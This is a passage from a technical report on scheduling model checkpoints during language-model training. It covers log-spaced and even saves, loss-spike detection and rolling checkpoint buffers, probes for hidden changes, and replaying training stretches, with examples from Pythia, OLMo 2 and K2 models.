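Unlike the older OLMo checkpoints, the early saves of OLMo 2 7B could help settle when induction heads form in such models. The onset law predicts the rise at roughly steps 250 to 500, entirely between the saves at steps 150 and 600. The token window from Olsson and colleagues' models would place it at about steps 600 to 1,190, a range that includes five saves.

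The checkpoint spacing of the smallest OLMo 2 model is less clear. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* page describes a second run from the same starting weights, made to provide more early checkpoints. This run shares only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 with the original release. The original checkpoints on that site are therefore probably 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, apart in early training, although the repository lists a spacing of 1,000 steps for the whole family.

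### Do later transitions last longer?

Log spacing makes most sense if transitions that start later also last longer. One rule of thumb holds that every known transition takes up more than about 5 percent of training on a logarithmic scale of steps. If a transition runs from step t1 to step t2 in a run of T steps, the rule says that

ln(t2/t1) / ln(T) > 0.05, or t2/t1 > T^0.05

For Pythia's 143,000 steps, the smallest allowed ratio is 1.8. If the rule held, about 20 × n log-spaced saves would guarantee n saves during every transition, whatever the length of the run. For example, 60 saves would capture three points in each transition.

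Log-spaced saves can catch the formation of induction heads, which ends at twice the step where it starts and so takes up 5.8 percent of Pythia's run on a log scale. They can more easily catch the slow changes that van der Wal and colleagues found between steps 10,000 and 100,000, when most of their smaller models lost accuracy on some benchmarks. A schedule with only a few saves per power of ten would have caught that decline.

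Several other changes break the rule. If the loss drop in BERT ran from step 20,000 to step 30,000, its ratio was 1.5, which is too small for any run longer than about 3,300 steps. The rise in retrieval heads in OLMo 2 7B had a ratio of about 1.04 if it lasted one average gap between Bayram's checkpoints. Olmo 3's temporary collapse on the arithmetic test had a ratio of at most 1.02. A loss spike can last a single step at any point in training.

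One can reasonably treat spikes and temporary swings as a different kind of event from the formation of a lasting structure. If the rule covers only lasting structures, the retrieval heads are the main late exception, and there is some doubt about how reliable their count is. But the known transitions are a biased sample, because researchers have looked hardest at early training and widely spaced late checkpoints can hide a change that reverses quickly.

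The rule's result also depends on the unit of measurement. Pythia's run covers 300 billion tokens, so 5 percent of it on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 3.7. The formation of induction heads then takes up only 2.6 percent and fails the test. Even in steps, the threshold rises with the length of the run, so the same transition can pass in a short run and fail in a long one. The ratio t2/t1 doesn't depend on the unit or the length of the run, which makes it a better basis for a schedule.

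Late changes are the main reason to add evenly spaced saves. Biderman and colleagues reported that after step 65,000, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on tasks whose terms were common in the training data. On a schedule of pure doubling, the nearest saves would be at steps 65,536 and 131,072, with almost half the run between them. Saves every 1,000 steps let researchers locate a change at that point to within 2 percent.

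### Small shifts on a coarse log scale

A schedule with a factor of 2 also makes it hard to measure how much the timing of a change differs between runs. He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million weights and saved each mostly at powers of two. Three of the runs differed only in the readout's learning rate. With each fourfold increase in that rate, the typical feature was strongest one checkpoint earlier, moving from step 128 to 64 to 32. The true shifts could have been well above or below a factor of 2.

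The fourth run used a learning-rate warmup of 715 steps instead of 1,430. The typical peak in feature strength stayed at step 64, but on this save schedule a feature could peak noticeably earlier and still be strongest at the same checkpoint. At step 1,024, where the features were changing most, the loss was 0.52 nats lower than in the ordinary run, so the shorter warmup did speed up early learning. Its effect on the features may have been too small to move the typical peak to an earlier checkpoint.

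The same experiment contains a false peak caused by uneven gaps. The computing job stopped after 11 hours and saved an extra checkpoint near step 2,479, leaving a gap of under 450 steps before it and about 1,600 after it. In three of the four runs, the feature directions seemed to turn most during the longer gap, which He and colleagues attribute to its length. Dividing each change by the length of its gap helps, but researchers have to choose whether to measure that length in steps or on a logarithmic scale, and the choice can move the peak.

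Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far the directions that encode linguistic information turned between one checkpoint and the next. The angle grew until about step 1,000, stayed roughly level until about step 10,000, and then fell to around 20 degrees. They interpret the fall as a sign that the models were stabilizing. The save schedule may explain part of the fall, because the ratio between the step numbers of neighbouring Pythia checkpoints also shrinks later in the run.

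### Restarting the dense part

Log-spaced and hybrid schedules assume that a model changes fastest just after step 0. But it may also change quickly whenever the developers alter the data or the learning rate. In the fine-tuning experiment with "longing" and "yearning", for example, the model's preference moved sharply at the ninth step on new data. After such a change, the number of steps since the change matters more for scheduling saves than the total number of steps.

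A single save schedule can fit different stages of training badly, as in OLMo 2 7B. Its first stage lasted 928,646 steps, while each of its three second-stage runs lasted only 11,931. The second stage used a different mixture of data, which Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B* describes as half high-quality web text and half material such as academic writing, questions and answers, and mathematics. By the start of that stage, a log-spaced schedule with a factor of 1.1 would have had gaps of about 93,000 steps, nearly eight times the length of each second-stage run. Saving every 1,000 steps gives about a dozen checkpoints per run, but the first comes after 4.2 billion tokens of the new mixture.

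If the change happens at step c, developers can restart the dense part by saving at

c, c + 1, c + 2, c + 4, c + 8, …

until the gaps reach the usual spacing. With a usual spacing of 1,000 steps, this adds about eleven saves per change. The save at step c is important because it records the model just before it sees the new data. Checkpoint names should make the two clocks easy to tell apart. Ai2 includes the stage, the step within it and the number of tokens in each name.

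The same method works for other events that developers can predict. Half of the Pythia models trained on about 207 billion tokens of data with near-duplicates removed, so they began a second pass through it near step 98,700. Biderman and colleagues suggest comparing models shortly before and after that point to study the effects of repeated data. The nearest checkpoints, at steps 98,000 and 99,000, are close enough for comparing benchmark scores but could miss an immediate reaction to the first repeated batches.

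Extra saves are also useful around changes in the learning rate, because without them it is hard to tell whether those changes affected the model. Conjecture noticed that some attention weights in two Pythia models suddenly moved further from their starting values at around step 20,000, and suggested that the learning rate might have finished rising there. In the retrained suite it finishes rising at step 1,430, so this explanation looks unlikely unless the first release used a very different schedule. Closely spaced saves around both steps would allow a direct comparison.

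### Counting in steps or in tokens

If the batch size stays constant, scheduling saves by steps or by tokens gives the same checkpoints within one run. The choice matters when researchers compare runs with different settings and want the densely spaced checkpoints to cover the same transition in each.

For induction heads, the better unit for placing the dense part of the schedule depends on which setting varies. Under the onset law, the onset varies by a factor of 6 in steps and 21 in tokens across batches of 4 to 512 sequences, so steps are better. Across context lengths of 32 to 2,048 tokens, it varies by a factor of 13 in steps and 5 in tokens, so tokens are better. In either case, the dense part has to be wide enough to cover the remaining variation.

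A schedule in tokens can also include points at which no new checkpoint can be saved. In the largest-batch runs of Aoyama and colleagues, each step used 524,288 tokens, so the saves planned for 250,000 and 500,000 tokens both fell before the end of the first step. In their smallest-batch runs with the same context length, the 250,000-token save came after 61 steps.

A schedule in steps has the opposite problem when model sizes use different batch sizes. One thousand steps is 2.1 billion tokens for OLMo 2 1B, 4.2 billion for the 7B and 8.4 billion for the 13B. If all three were saved every 1,000 steps, their first checkpoints after initialization with equal amounts of training data would be at 8.4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed in all of them. The retrained Pythia suite avoids this because every model uses the same batch size, although the shared batch size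 also led to the mistaken two-billion-token hypothesis.

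## Loss spikes and saving triggered by events

Developers can schedule extra saves around a planned change of data or learning rate, but they do not know when the loss will spike. Many spikes last only a few steps, so any practical schedule will miss most of the short ones. Instead, the training program can monitor the loss or another metric and keep extra checkpoints when it changes unusually.

### What sets off a spike

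*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates a loss spike with a model that has only two weights, w1 and w2, and this loss:

loss = ½ × (w1 × w2 − 1)²

Any two weights whose product is 1 give a loss of zero, so the best settings form a valley. The curvature across the valley floor is w1² + w2², which is large where one weight is much bigger than the other. Near the floor, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from it by about

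1 − η × curvature

If η × curvature is greater than 2, this factor is below −1. Each step overshoots the floor and lands further up the other side, so the loss climbs. The loss falls again once the weights reach a flatter part of the valley. With η = 0.95, the loss in the example rises tenfold within two steps. The weights settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit of 2/η = 2.11.

Measuring the curvature might therefore give some warning of a spike. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that a refined measure of this kind matched all seven spikes in a small transformer, although the random choice of training examples made precise prediction difficult. Nobody has settled whether spikes in large runs have the same cause.

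The data alone do not determine when a spike occurs either. In their work on quantization, Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that had triggered fast spikes and restored an earlier optimizer state. This only postponed the next spikes, so the cause lay partly in the weights or the optimizer's state. A developer therefore could not schedule saves by searching the data beforehand for batches that would trigger spikes.

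### Counting spikes in six models

*K2-Horizon* has unusually complete records of spikes. The K2 Team ran one detector over the loss at every step of pre-training for all six models. The detector computes how far the loss is above its recent level, in units of its usual fluctuation:

z(t) = [y(t) − m(t)] / [1.4826 × MAD(t)]

1. Take the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1 percent of the training run, or 11,000 steps in a run of 1.1 million. This is m(t), and y(t) is the current loss.
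2. For each step in the window, take the absolute difference between the loss and the rolling median at that step. The median of these differences is MAD(t), the median absolute deviation.
3. Start an episode at the first step where z is above 5.
4. End the episode once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. Medians work better than averages because a few extreme losses in the window barely change them. In the mild spike where the loss reached 1.07 instead of 0.89, z was about 15, so a typical fluctuation at that point was about 0.012.

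The team counted episodes both in the training that led to each final model and in discarded branches, stretches of training it abandoned by going back to an earlier checkpoint.

| Model | Steps | Episodes in final history | Episodes on discarded branches | Discarded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3% |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 21% |
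| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 9% |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 69% |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 35% |

In the final histories, the rate ranges from about 3 episodes per 100,000 steps in the 36B model to about 40 in the first phase of the 375B flagship. Model size does not explain the differences, since the 7B model had four times as many episodes as the 32B model over the same number of steps. The 184 discarded episodes in the flagship's first phase include repeats, because a spike that came back after a restart counted as a new episode.

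The spikes were too spread out for dense early saves to cover them. About half of the 977 episodes in the final histories fell in the first 40 percent of their runs, only slightly more than an even spread would give. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model from the same group, found the vast majority of spikes in the first 40 percent. The K2 Team suspects that the newer runs kept spiking because most of them held the learning rate at its peak. The 0.9B model, whose learning rate declined during training, had 91 percent of its episodes in the first 40 percent.

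### The odds of saving during a spike

Half of the episodes in the flagship's first phase lasted four steps or fewer. Saving every 250 steps would catch a given four-step episode 1.6 percent of the time (4/250), and saving every 5,000 steps would catch it 0.08 percent of the time. If all 83 episodes in the final history of that phase had lasted four steps, saving every 250 steps would have caught one or two, and saving every 5,000 steps would most likely have caught none. Saving the flagship's weights at every step of both phases would catch every episode, but would take about 340 petabytes of storage.

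Long spikes are easier to catch. One spike in the same phase began at step 84,114 and raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4. The loss was still above its usual level when the team abandoned the branch at step 84,547. Saves every 250 steps would catch this spike twice, at steps 84,250 and 84,500, while saves every 5,000 steps would miss it.

The long spikes also do more damage. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and have little effect, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation from an older model with 65 billion weights. The training program scaled down any gradient above a fixed size. Spikes usually came with large gradients, so the updates at those steps stayed small. In spikes of more than 100 steps, however,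 some gradients were below the limit and so were not scaled down, and those spikes harmed the model.

A fixed schedule may therefore be enough for studying the damage from long spikes, but it is poorly suited to studying how spikes begin, because even a long spike begins within a few steps.

### The K2-Horizon loss monitor

The K2 Team used a simpler test than the z-score to decide when to intervene in the flagship run. Its half-hourly monitor applied two rules to the last 35 minutes of the loss log:

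| Rule | Window | Every loss above | Largest loss above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5 steps | 0.95 | 0.99 | Notify the engineers |
| Restart | 10 steps | 0.97 | 1.2 | Go back to the last 250-step checkpoint at or before the first flagged step |

Consecutive readings overlap by five minutes, so a ten-step window fits within a single reading if each step takes less than about 30 seconds.

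The monitor is designed to ignore short spikes. The one-step jump to 1.07 could not trigger either rule because the losses around it were near 0.89. At that loss level, 0.95 corresponds to a z of about 5, so an episode of four steps or fewer is too short to fill even the alert window. A program that saved checkpoints only when this monitor fired would miss at least half of the episodes in the final history of phase 1.

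The thresholds are fixed loss values, so they also stop working when the normal loss changes. In phase 2, after a change of data, the loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps and was still 0.98 over the last 1,000. With the thresholds above, the alert would have fired through most of that phase. *K2-Horizon* notes that engineers have to retune the thresholds when the loss range shifts. A z-score adjusts automatically, but after an abrupt change its window takes time to fill with new values.

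The monitor in *K2-V2* used the same kind of rules but checked them at every step. When it found a severe spike, it restarted the run from a stable checkpoint and backed up the relevant checkpoints. That backup is a simple form of saving triggered by an event.

### Gradient norms give a few steps' warning

If an alarm fired well before a loss spike, the training program could start saving checkpoints in time. The gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient, is an obvious candidate for triggering the alarm because training programs usually log it already.

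The K2 Team modelled the probability that a spike begins at a given step of the flagship's training, using the gradient norm over earlier steps, the number of recent spikes, and the time since the last spike and the last restart. The gradient norm gave a clear signal only over the last ten steps. For each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the norm over those steps, the odds of a spike rose by a factor of 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier added nothing measurable. The team warns that the rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike.

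The lead time is similarly short in smaller models. *SPAM* (2025) compares the steps at which the loss and the gradients of individual layers jumped. In one model with 60 million weights, the loss jumped at step 207, and the gradients in most of the listed layers first jumped one or two steps earlier.

The signal is also weak. In the final history of phase 1, a spike began about once every 2,500 steps. A norm three standard deviations above normal would raise the odds about sevenfold (1.9³), to roughly 1 in 370 per step. Even if the norm stayed that high for ten steps, the chance of a spike would be under 3 percent. A program that began saving at this signal would therefore usually record no spike. When a spike did follow, the program would have saved at most the ten steps before it and missed any earlier change in the weights.

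### Keeping a rolling buffer

The program can compensate for the late alarm by continuously saving checkpoints to a rolling buffer, where each new checkpoint overwrites the oldest. When an alarm fires, the program stops overwriting and copies the buffer to permanent storage. This keeps the checkpoints from before the spike, even though nothing unusual was visible when they were saved.

The buffer has to reach back past both the alarm delay and the lead-up that researchers want to study. If the alarm fires A steps after the onset, researchers want H steps from before it, and the program saves every b steps, the buffer needs

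n = (A + H)/b + 1 checkpoints, with the fraction rounded up

The delay has two parts. A rule that needs k high losses in a row can fire at the earliest k − 1 steps after the onset. A monitor that reads the log only every 30 minutes can add up to 1,800/s steps, where s is the number of seconds per step. For the ten-step restart rule and a lead-up of 100 steps, the buffer needs this many checkpoints:

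| How often the monitor reads the loss | Longest delay | Saving every step | Saving every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 9 steps | 110 | 12 |
| Every 30 minutes, 10 seconds per step | 189 steps | 290 | 30 |
| Every 30 minutes, 5 seconds per step | 369 steps | 470 | 48 |
| Every 30 minutes, 2 seconds per step | 909 steps | 1,010 | 102 |

Reading the loss at every step adds almost no overhead, far less than the other improvements, and at 10 seconds per step it cuts the buffer by more than half. These figures assume that the spike is severe enough to trigger the rule as soon as it begins. If the loss climbs slowly at first, the buffer has to be longer.

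The 7B K2-Horizon model would be a good candidate because it had the most episodes and its weights take only 18 gigabytes. A buffer of 110 copies would take 2 terabytes, and a buffer of 290 copies would take 5.2 terabytes. For the flagship, 110 copies would take 83 terabytes, but 12 copies taken ten steps apart would take only 9 terabytes. Each server in the cluster had about 1.6 terabytes of main memory, so the smaller flagship buffer would fill the memory of about six servers, or use a small part of the memory of many. Including the optimizer's state would make these buffers several times larger.

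*Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (2020) describes an earlier method that keeps temporary copies in memory to detect changes in the incoming data. The program stores a copy of the weights every D steps. Once a copy is T steps old, the program tests the copy's predictions on the data that arrived since, then deletes it. About T/D copies are in memory at any time. A rolling buffer for loss spikes would work much like this, except that an alarm would cancel the deletion.

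The program should also save densely after the alarm. It could save at every step for the first 20 steps and then at doubling gaps, which would cover more than 400 further steps with fewer than 30 checkpoints. The failing branch has to keep running a little longer for this to work, which uses extra compute, because a monitor that restarts training immediately ends the spike that researchers want to study.

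### What saving at every step costs

Engineers have built several systems that save at every step, mainly to lose less work when hardware fails. According to *Checkmate* (2025), an average failure wastes about 4,096 processor-hours when a run on 16,000 processors saves every 30 minutes. The systems differ in what they store, which matters when using them to study training.

*FastPersist* (2024) reports slowdowns of under 5 percent for models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights when it writes a checkpoint at every step. *LayerCheck* (2026) reports slowdowns of 11.7 to 20 percent across three models. In LayerCheck's tests, training a 7-billion-weight model with GEMINI, an older system, took 3.76 times as long as with LayerCheck, which works out to more than four times as long as training without checkpoints. The two papers used different hardware and models, so FastPersist's lower percentages do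 not show that it is the better system.

LayerCheck reduces the work of saving a checkpoint by not rewriting layers that have hardly changed. This is sensible for recovery after a failure, but a checkpoint may contain layers from slightly different steps, which could hide the small changes that precede a spike.

A program can also store what changed instead of the whole model. *TierCheck* (2026) builds its frequent checkpoints from compressed gradients and takes 3.1 to 3.2 seconds to write one for a model with 20 billion weights, so it can save every step if steps take longer than that. Checkmate sends copies of the gradients over the network. Starting from one full checkpoint, the optimizer can apply the stored gradients in order and rebuild every later step. With 32-bit numbers, the weights and AdamW's two running averages take 12 bytes per weight, while a 16-bit gradient takes 2, so each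 additional step needs about a sixth of the space of a full checkpoint. If the compression discards information, the rebuilt weights will be approximate.

*FFTrainer* (2025) describes a system that, at every step, copies only the part of each processor's state that exists nowhere else in the cluster to a neighbour's memory. It writes a complete checkpoint only at long intervals, such as every 500 steps.

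*Beam Model Technical Report* describes the largest reported saves. During reinforcement learning, the model's developers wrote a full 14.5-terabyte checkpoint every two steps, and they describe the effect on training speed as negligible because the writing overlapped with later steps. In pre-training they saved 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps, though a reinforcement-learning step can take much longer than a pre-training step.

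These systems show that copying the model at or near every step is feasible. Recovery requires only the latest good copy, so researchers who want a buffer of recent copies would have to change the rule for deleting older ones.

### Checkpoints released from two K2-65B spikes

Almost all published checkpoints come from successful training, but the open-model project LLM360 also released some from two failed branches of K2-65B (described by Liu and colleagues). After each of two severe loss spikes, the developers let training continue for a time before returning to an earlier checkpoint.

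According to LLM360's *K2 Loss Spike 1*, the first spike came after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. The developers restarted from checkpoint 160, and the loss returned to normal. According to LLM360's *K2 Loss Spike 2*, the second spike came at checkpoint 186 of the restarted run and lasted about 8 checkpoints. LLM360 uploaded each checkpoint from the spikes along with the checkpoint from the same point in the normal run.

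Both branches in each pair start from the same weights, so a researcher can measure how far apart they are after equal amounts of training and identify which abilities the failing branch lost. The stretch from checkpoint 186 to about 194 may exist in three versions, because the first failed branch had already covered it.

The release is much less useful for studying how the spikes began. The first stage of training covered 1.4 trillion tokens in 360 checkpoints, with about 4.2 million tokens per step, so neighbouring checkpoints are about 930 steps apart. The first ten checkpoints listed for the first spike are the even numbers from 160 to 178, which are about 1,860 steps apart. The onset fell somewhere in the first gap. This spacing implies that the first spike lasted roughly 32,000 steps and the second 7,400, so many checkpoints cover the aftermath. A buffer of even a dozen closely spaced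 checkpoints from before each onset would have captured the lead-up to it.

### Probes for changes the loss does not show

A loss alarm cannot trigger a save for a change that leaves the loss smooth, such as the 28-point benchmark drop in the 3.7B K2-Horizon model. To catch such changes, the training program has to run a probe (a small test of the model's behaviour or internal structure) at regular intervals.

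The prefix-matching score takes little enough computation to run at every training step. Ten test sequences of 100 tokens each add up to 1,000 tokens. A Pythia step processes 2.1 million tokens and also computes gradients, which roughly triples the work per token, so the probe would add less than 0.02 percent to the computation. Fast attention software does not store the attention weights that the score needs, so the program would have to run the test sequences through a slower version, but this would add little computation because the sequences are so short.

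The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues takes even less computation, because the program already computes the loss at every position. It only has to log the average losses at the 50th and 500th tokens before combining them with the losses at other positions.

The invented curve used earlier, which rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between steps 1,110 and 1,330, shows how a probe could reduce the number of checkpoints needed to capture a fast change. Suppose the program computes the score every 10 steps, keeps a buffer of saves 10 steps apart, and raises an alarm when the score passes 0.1, which happens at step 1,120. If the buffer reaches back 120 steps and dense saving continues until the score passes 0.9, researchers get 34 checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 1,330. Saving every 10 steps throughout a run as long as Pythia's would produce 14,300 checkpoints.

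Probes can also reveal some faults much earlier than the loss does. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, deliberately reduced the numerical precision of part of the attention computation in a model with 8 billion weights. They then examined how the attention weights had changed over the previous 500 steps. By step 15,000, one measure of how many directions these changes were spread over had fallen to 51 percent of its value in a healthy run, while the same measure on the weights themselves was still at 96 percent. The loss kept falling, and a benchmark score improved, until the loss began to rise at about step 19,000.

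That lead of 4,000 steps would leave plenty of time to start saving. But Huang and colleagues recognized the fault by comparing the run with a healthy one, which developers of large models don't usually have. They had also caused the fault themselves, so they knew where to look. The probe needs a copy of the attention weights from 500 steps earlier, which a long enough rolling buffer would already hold.

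Slow divergences can also show early signs. Chen and colleagues computed the model's final token scores at both low and high precision, and found that the difference grew by orders of magnitude before the loss diverged. A probe could repeat this comparison on a few sequences during training.

### False alarms and biased collections

A lower threshold misses fewer events but causes more false alarms. If the noise in the loss were normally distributed, z would exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million steps and exceed 3 about once in 740. A run of 1.1 million steps would then have, on average, less than one false alarm at a threshold of 5 and about 1,500 at a threshold of 3.

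Real losses probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. In the second and third stages of the flagship's mid-training, the K2 Team's detector found ten episodes in 18,500 steps, all with z between 5.0 and 5.8. Normally distributed noise would almost never produce even one. The episodes could be small real disturbances or just unusually hard batches.

The threshold for saving can be lower than the threshold for restarting a run. A false restart discards good training, while a false save only takes up storage until somebody deletes it, and a missed event may be impossible to recover. The K2 monitor's alert rule could protect the buffer when it notifies the engineers. The program would still need to limit how often it keeps a buffer, because the flagship's loss spiked repeatedly around the same steps after some restarts, and each recurrence would have triggered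 another save.

Whatever the threshold, the saved checkpoints are biased towards events that the alarm can detect. Huang and colleagues saw this when they compared their attention probe with a second probe on the router, the part of their model that selects which groups of weights process each token. At step 15,000 of the faulty run, the attention measure was about 13 percent below normal, but the router measure differed by less than 0.6 percent, so a program that monitored only the router would have saved nothing.

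The bias also affects what researchers can conclude from the saved checkpoints. If every saved buffer ends in a spike, a feature of the weights may appear in all of them and look like a warning sign, even though it is just as common when no spike follows. The K2 Team could test the gradient norm because it also had the norm for ordinary steps. To allow the same test for weights, the program should occasionally keep a buffer at a randomly chosen step. In phase 1 of the flagship, 83 random buffers would give one comparison for each spike in the final history.

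Regular saves should continue alongside the triggered ones, and each checkpoint's name should show why the program kept it. Otherwise, anyone who averages a metric over all the checkpoints will give far too much weight to the few steps when training was going wrong.

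## Recovering missing steps by running training again

A triggered save only works if somebody sets up the trigger before the change happens. If a change has already happened between two checkpoints, researchers can try a replay, which means repeating that stretch of training from the earlier checkpoint and saving more often. The second run may not follow the first exactly, so they also have to check whether it shows the same change.

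### How a replay works

Take the model that has no induction head at step 1,000 but has one at step 2,000. To replay the bracket, researchers would

1. load the checkpoint from step 1,000, including the optimizer's state, the step number (which sets the learning rate) and the state of any random number generators;
2. move to the batch of data that the original run used next;
3. train to step 2,000 with the same code and settings, and if possible on the same kind and number of processors;
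4. save every few steps, or compute the prefix-matching score at every step and save only around the rise;
5. compare the losses with the original log, and the final weights with the stored checkpoint from step 2,000.

A replay can also log measures that the original run did not. The comparison at the end shows how far to trust the replay. If its losses and the original's on the same batches drift as far apart as those of two unrelated runs, the replay has become a new run that shares only its first 1,000 steps with the original.

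The fraction of the original compute needed is the number of steps replayed divided by the number in the whole run. Replaying one 1,000-step interval of Pythia would take 1,000/143,000 of the compute, or 0.7 percent. Replaying steps 512 to 1,000, where Li's previous-token heads mostly developed, would take 0.3 percent.

Rerunning even a small share of a large training run can take a lot of computation. A 5,000-step gap between the checkpoints the K2 Team kept is 1.1 percent of its flagship model's pre-training. The model uses about 24 billion of its weights per token. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, those 5,000 steps take slightly more computation than training the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion weights, from start to finish.

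### When only the weights are available

Public checkpoints often contain only the weights. A replay can start from them, but its first updates will be too large. AdamW divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If both averages start empty, the optimizer's standard correction makes the first update equal to the full learning rate for every weight, up or down. Later in a run, gradients from different batches partly cancel in the first average. With *K2-Horizon*'s setting of 0.9 for that average, and gradients that are pure noise, the typical update is

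√[(1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9)] ≈ 0.23

times the learning rate. The first update of the replay would be more than four times that size.

Raising the learning rate gradually avoids the jolt, but the K2 Team took 1,000 steps to do so when it restarted its flagship model from weights alone. That would take up an entire 1,000-step bracket. A better remedy is to rebuild the averages by computing gradients on the last 100 batches before the checkpoint and adding them to the averages without changing the weights. At the K2 Team's setting of 0.95, those batches make up 99.4 percent of the average of squared gradients. The result is still approximate, because the original gradients were computed with slightly earlier weights.

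Step 0 is an exception. The optimizer has no history there, so a replay from the starting weights loses nothing by lacking it.

Researchers also need the original data order. Van der Wal and colleagues released the shuffled datasets for their Pythia runs, so researchers can find the batch used at any step. Reshuffling the documents would not recover these batches. The training software joins documents into fixed-length sequences after shuffling, so a different shuffle produces sequences with different contents.

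Released weights may be rounded as well. The flagship's final weights take up two bytes each, while the training program kept four-byte copies.

### Two-stage search

Replay makes it possible to look for a change in two stages. Researchers first find its bracket among widely spaced checkpoints, then replay only that bracket with dense saves. If the run has T steps, the first checkpoints are D steps apart and the dense ones are b steps apart, the number of stored checkpoints is about

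T/D + D/b

An even grid with the same final spacing needs T/b. For a run as long as Pythia's, with D = 1,000, the numbers are:

| Final spacing | Even grid | Two-stage search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1,430 | 153 |
| 10 steps | 14,300 | 243 |
| 1 step | 143,000 | 1,143 |

The first stage can be quick if the change happened once and lasted. Researchers can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the run that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Eight tests are enough for 143 checkpoints. This search fails for a model that switches back and forth, like the OLMo 3 model that Wen and colleagues tested, because it may end at any one of the switches.

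The savings shrink as the number of changes grows. Finding ten changes in ten different brackets would take about 1,143 checkpoints at a final spacing of 10 steps, and the replays would repeat 7 percent of the run. The search also misses any event that begins and ends inside one bracket, because the checkpoints on either side show no sign of it. A loss spike in the log can still show which bracket to replay, but a brief change that leaves the loss smooth would go undetected.

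### What the statistics of zooming in prove

Lan, Banerjee and Michailidis (2009), in *Change-Point Estimation Under Adaptive Sampling*, studied the same strategy in a general form. In their problem, a curve has one sudden jump somewhere between 0 and 1. An experimenter wants to locate the jump and can take n noisy measurements at points of their choice.

If the measurements are spread over the whole interval, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the two-stage version, the experimenter spends n₁ measurements on the whole interval, estimates the jump's position, and takes the rest within K/n₁^γ of that estimate. Here K is a constant and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Lan and colleagues proved that the error then shrinks in proportion to

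1 / n^(1 + γ)

The window's width shrinks like 1/n^γ, so spreading a fixed share of the n measurements across it makes the gaps between them shrink like 1/n^(1+γ). With γ close to 1, doubling the number of measurements cuts the error to nearly a quarter instead of a half.

An equal split between the two stages gives the smallest error in their approximation. The checkpoint count, T/D + D/b, is also smallest when its two terms are equal.

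They tried the method on a simulated queueing system in which delays jump at a load of about 0.8. With 70 measurements spread over the whole range, the estimate of that load was 0.737, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.682 to 0.793. With 70 measurements taken in two stages, the estimate was 0.796, with an interval of 0.781 to 0.811.

The main danger is that noise in the first stage puts the window in the wrong place. Lan and colleagues removed a few extreme results caused by such misses before calculating some of their gains. In a three-stage version, the gain was small when they kept those results. With checkpoints, the risk is small if the score is clearly low on one side of the bracket and clearly high on the other. If the score is noisy, researchers should replay the neighbouring brackets too.

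The theory also assumes that the experimenter knows how many jumps there are, which researchers studying a training run usually do not. In addition, a transition looks like a jump only when the checkpoints are far apart compared with its length. Once they are closer together than that, adding more checkpoints shows the transition's shape in more detail but cannot narrow it to a single training step.

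The most important assumption for replay is that the second stage measures the same curve as the first. A replayed training run may violate this assumption, unlike a queueing simulation.

### A new run of Pythia-14M

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* describes how researchers trained a new model to get the missing steps they needed. They were studying influence, meaning how much the loss on one piece of text would change if another piece counted slightly more in training. To estimate it at a checkpoint, they sampled many nearby weight settings and measured whether the losses on the two pieces rose and fell together.

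On Pythia's public checkpoints, influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to change around step 128 and kept growing for about 30,000 steps. The checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 were too far apart to show this change in detail, so the researchers trained a Pythia-14M model from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. This gave them 91 checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 10,000, compared with ten in the public release.

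They tested the new model on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared a token. At first, the losses on repeated tokens in different sequences were nearly uncorrelated. Then their correlation rose suddenly, peaked and levelled off, while the correlations that involved unrepeated tokens stayed low. An induction head would explain this, because the same head helps to predict the repeat in every sequence. A change in the weights that damages the head therefore raises the loss in all of them.

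The heads' induction scores began to rise just before the correlation did. That order makes sense if the heads cause the correlation, but the gap was so small that the graph's caption describes the two as rising together. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, both increases would probably have first appeared at the same checkpoint.

The new run used the same dataset as the original, but in a different order and on different hardware, so it can show what the change typically looks like but not when it happened in the public model. Aoyama and colleagues found that the onset of induction heads varied little between random seeds, so a new run is a reasonable stand-in for the original when studying this particular transition. To measure the effect of data order, researchers could compare three public Pythia-160M runs in which van der Wal and colleagues varied only the data order.

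Running training again also allows experiments. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports a separate test with a model of 3 million weights, in which tokens in repeated patterns counted four times as much during a single 500-step window. Every run had the same starting weights and data order, so only the timing of the window differed. Induction heads normally formed at about step 7,000. With a window starting at step 4,000 or 5,000, they formed as early as step 5,000, but the earliest windows delayed them or kept stable heads from forming. With a complete checkpoint from step 4,000, researchers could test windows starting at that step or later without repeating the first 4,000 steps.

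### The restart of OLMo 2 1B

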